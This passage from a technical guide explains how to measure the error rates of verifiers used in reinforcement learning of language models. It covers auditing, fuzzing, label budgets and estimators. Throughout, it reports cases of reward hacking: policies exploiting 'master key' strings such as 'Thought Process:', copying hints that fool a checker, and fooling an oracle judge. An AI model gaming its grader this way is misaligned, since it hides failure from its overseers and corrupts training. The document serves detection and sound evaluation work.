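Researchers often create flawed chains by altering sound ones, since they then know where the error is. But a verifier may catch these alterations more easily than a policy's own mistakes. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for systems that detect fake citations, two language models caught 87% to 94% of the fakes made by altering citations, but 72% and 73% of those GPT-5.1 had generated. GPT-5.1 caught only 66% of its own fakes. Someone who tested only on altered citations would have greatly underestimated how many generated ones get through.

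*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) makes the related theoretical argument that an FPR of 10% could come from random errors or from a verifier that always accepts the same tenth of flawed chains. To tell the two apart, a developer can run the verifier several times on each flawed chain and see whether it keeps accepting the same ones. The test must use the policy's own errors, because a synthetic set may not include the ones the verifier consistently misses.

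### How many chains need labels?

Only flawed chains can be used to estimate the FPR. If 90% of a policy's chains are sound, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 900 sound chains for estimating the TPR and 100 flawed ones for the FPR. Suppose the verifier accepts 810 of the sound chains and 10 of the flawed ones. The 95% confidence interval is about 88% to 92% for the TPR and about 5% to 17% for the FPR. As the policy improves, flawed chains become rarer, so measuring the FPR with the same precision takes more labels.

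| Flawed chains labeled | Upper limit on FPR if the verifier accepts none | 95% interval if it accepts 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 13% to 29% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 16% to 24% |
| 1,600 | 0.19% | 18% to 22% |

The middle column uses the rule of three, an approximation that sets the upper limit on the FPR at 3 divided by the number of flawed chains. A verifier that accepts none of 300 flawed chains could still have an FPR of about 1%, because at that rate it would have a 5% chance of accepting none (0.99³⁰⁰). In the earlier example where 5% of chains were sound, 90% precision required an FPR of about 0.5%. Supporting a claim that the FPR is that low would take about 600 flawed chains with no false acceptances.

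These calculations assume independent chains, but a verifier that misjudges one chain for a problem is more likely to misjudge others for the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to one problem, although differences in difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, 800 chains from 100 problems provide only about as much information as 170 independent chains:

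800 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 170

Labeling one chain from each of 800 problems would therefore be much more informative than labeling eight from each of 100.

#### Sampling by verdict

A random sample may contain few accepted flawed chains, so an auditor may prefer to sample accepted and rejected chains separately. Let a be the share of all chains that the verifier accepts, h the flawed share of the accepted chains, and r the sound share of the rejected ones. Then:

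FPR = a × h / (a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − r))

For the running example, a is 0.62, h is 0.129 and r is 0.158, which gives the correct FPR of 0.20. If the auditor labeled 200 accepted and 200 rejected chains but forgot to weight them, the estimated FPR would be about 0.13, because the sample contains too many rejected chains.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports an audit of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checkers for proposed counterexamples to mathematical theorems, and one of the researchers judged 101 accepted and 76 rejected outputs from trained models. The audit found no acceptance or rejection caused by an incorrect checker and no evidence of reward hacking. Even if all 101 accepted outputs were valid, the 95% upper bound on the share of accepted outputs that are hacked would be about 3%, by the rule of three.

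### Looking for rare triggers

A random sample can easily miss a trigger that the policy rarely writes. If the trigger appears in one chain out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including it, but a training run with 500,000 chains would include it about 50 times.

Some triggers, such as the "master keys" mentioned earlier, are so odd that an ordinary test set would never contain them. Gupta and Joshi report an average FPR on such strings of 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. When researchers trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

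#### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tests a program with many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray starts with tasks that have known answers and generates responses that contradict themselves, leave out the final-answer marker or contain other planned defects. The verifier under test and a stricter one grade each response. Responses that only the verifier under test accepts are the most useful, because they point to specific bugs.

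This also shows which fixes matter. Ray's defective mathematics checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses in one test. Requiring a marked final answer reduced that number to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, but stricter number matching then reduced the number to zero.

Fuzzing can reveal a weakness that an average hides. When Ray tested math-verify, all ten false acceptances were responses that contained the right value but didn't present it as the final answer. The verifier accepted every response of this kind and none of the other 50 wrong ones, so its overall FPR of 17% depends on how many such responses Ray included. These acceptances are errors only if the task requires a clearly marked answer.

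Ray also ran a search whose only feedback was whether each response earned a reward. In 94 of 100 trials, it found a way to exploit the defective mathematics checker within two attempts, and in every trial it did so within four. However, the search chose from a fixed pool of templates, so a language model in training could take much longer to find the same bug.

#### Rewriting the reference answer

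*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests answer checkers without human labels by rewriting reference answers. Adding a period to an answer doesn't change its meaning, so a checker that rejects the rewritten version has produced a false negative. If the rewrite adds 1 to the answer, accepting it is a false positive. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. The acceptance rates of 53.8% to 95.2% reported earlier come from this audit.

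The audit counts wrong verdicts separately from missing ones. One checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites but accepted all the others. Another always returned a verdict but wrongly rejected 4.8% of the rewrites. The first checker needs a better parser, and the second needs better rules for comparing answers.

Xin's results also show how much an FPR can depend on the test set. One checker accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. Its FPR on off-by-one answers was 16.0%, the share of references that large. On a training set with only references below 10,000, that FPR would be zero.

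Neither method gives the error rates during training, because a policy won't produce the test responses in the same proportions as the test set. Developers therefore also need random samples of the policy's responses, and they need to repeat the search for triggers after each fix. Gupta and Joshi describe judges fine-tuned to reject known trigger tokens. A new search found other tokens that still produced FPRs of 8.75% to 31%.

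### Estimating the base rate from the acceptance rate

Labeling chains throughout training is expensive, so a developer may want to measure the error rates once and use the acceptance rate to track the policy's progress. Rearranging the earlier formula for the acceptance rate gives:

share of sound chains = (acceptance rate − FPR) / J

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges and provides confidence intervals. For the running example, it gives (0.62 − 0.20)/0.70 = 60%, the true base rate.

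Suppose the acceptance rate then rises to 80% during training. If the TPR is still 0.90, the base rate depends on what has happened to the FPR:

| Current FPR | Share of sound chains |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 86% |
| 0.60 | 67% |
| 0.65 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 33% |

With the old FPR, the policy appears to have improved by 26 points. But if the FPR has risen to 0.65, the policy hasn't improved, and if it has risen to 0.75, the policy has become much worse.

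*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this problem occurs when developers compare two models using error rates measured on only one of them. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. Using the same error rates for both models on these questions gave high confidence that the worse model was better. Comparing a policy before and after training carries the same risk.

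A small J makes the estimate unstable even when the rates are current, as it does with the backward correction. For Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on Qwen3-32B, where J was at most 0.17, a one-point error in the acceptance rate would change the estimate by about six points or more.

Fiedler finds that a method called PPI++ is usually more stable. It starts with the share of sound chains in a fresh labeled sample and adjusts for the difference between the sample and the rest of the chains:

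estimate = sound share of sample + λ × (overall acceptance rate − acceptance rate in sample)

The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose 58% of the labeled chains are sound, the verifier accepts 59% of them, and it accepts 62% of all chains. With λ at 0.7, the estimated share of sound chains is 58 + 0.7 × (62 − 59) = 60.1%. However, each new checkpoint needs its own labels.

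### Why verdicts alone can't reveal reward hacking

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a training log whose only information about correctness is the verifier's verdicts can't show whether the policy is hacking the reward. Two training runs could have the same starting model, problems, verifier, random choices and verdicts, even though every accepted chain is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. The policy would then receive the same updates and write the same chains in both runs, so the logs would be identical. An alarm that relies only on the log would have to go off in both runs or in neither.

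Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on a log of those verdicts can guarantee accepting fewer wrong chains without risking the loss of correct ones.

The proof covers only methods that have no information beyond the verdicts. A person who reads the chains and understands the task has more information than that, and a stronger model may too, so these results don't rule out detecting reward hacking.

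#### How the hacked share grows

With a as the acceptance rate and h as the hacked share, the share of all chains that are both correct and accepted is a × (1 − h). In the running example, this is 0.62 × 0.871 = 54%. If acceptance rises to 80% while the hacked share rises to 40%, it falls to 48%, even though the reward has gone up. In general, correct accepted chains become rarer when:

a × (growth rate of h) > (1 − h) × (growth rate of a)

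Moya and colleagues identify two effects that determine whether the hacked share grows. First, accepted wrong chains contribute more to each update as they become more common. In a simple model with one correct response, one accepted wrong response and one rejected response, the more common accepted response becomes even more common relative to the other, although both earn the same reward.

The second effect, called leakage, arises because a language model uses the same parameters to write every chain. An update that favors correct chains over rejected ones can also make accepted wrong chains more likely, sometimes by more than it does the correct ones. Leakage can also reduce the hacked share.

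In simulations of a simple choice problem, the effect of training depended on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. At 10%, training improved both reward and correctness. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout the recorded period.

#### What audits add

An audit checks whether an accepted chain is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits both to measure the hacked share and to change the training update. Their correction makes the wrong chains found by the audit less likely, but omits any part of the change that would alter how fast the acceptance rate grows. If the verifier accepts every correct chain, reducing wrongly accepted chains without changing the acceptance rate's growth makes correct chains more common.

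They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the verifier accepted, and 40% responses that it rejected.

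| Training method | Correct responses on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| GRPO with audits of a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |
| GRPO with audits of all accepted responses | 97.2% |

After GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses, and nearly all the accepted ones were wrong. The results suggest that a modest number of audits can help a lot, but the setup was favorable because the audits were always right and the model had already learned both the correct method and the shortcut. Long reasoning chains would be harder to audit and could contain many different kinds of error.

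The assumption that the verifier accepts every correct chain also matters. If it rejects some, the policy may stop writing them because they earn no reward, and the total share of correct chains can fall even while accepted wrong ones become rarer. An audit of only the accepted chains would miss this. In the running example, it would find the 54% of chains that are sound and accepted but not the 6% that are sound and rejected. The limits on what can be learned from verdicts still apply when the verifier has false negatives.

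### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol because studies rarely describe their verifiers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. Combined with the points about labels and thresholds above, it suggests that a study should report:

- how it defines a sound chain, who or what assigned the labels, and whether anyone checked them
- the verifier's name, version, settings and threshold, along with the share of chains that received no verdict
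- TPR and FPR on the policy's own chains at the start and end of training, with the counts, confidence intervals and base rates
- the results of fuzzing or other searches for triggers, separately from the rates on ordinary chains
- the oracle reward alongside the training reward throughout training
- results for the final and best checkpoints, and how much they vary between random seeds

A checking library's settings deserve as much attention as its name. Xin found that two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent answers.

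One reason to log the oracle reward throughout training is that measuring the rates only at the start and end can't show when a problem began. The oracle can also make mistakes, especially if it is another language model. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a reasoning judge. The policy's outputs also fooled the stronger judge that served as the oracle, and it reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. People should therefore check a sample of the chains that both the verifier and the oracle accept.
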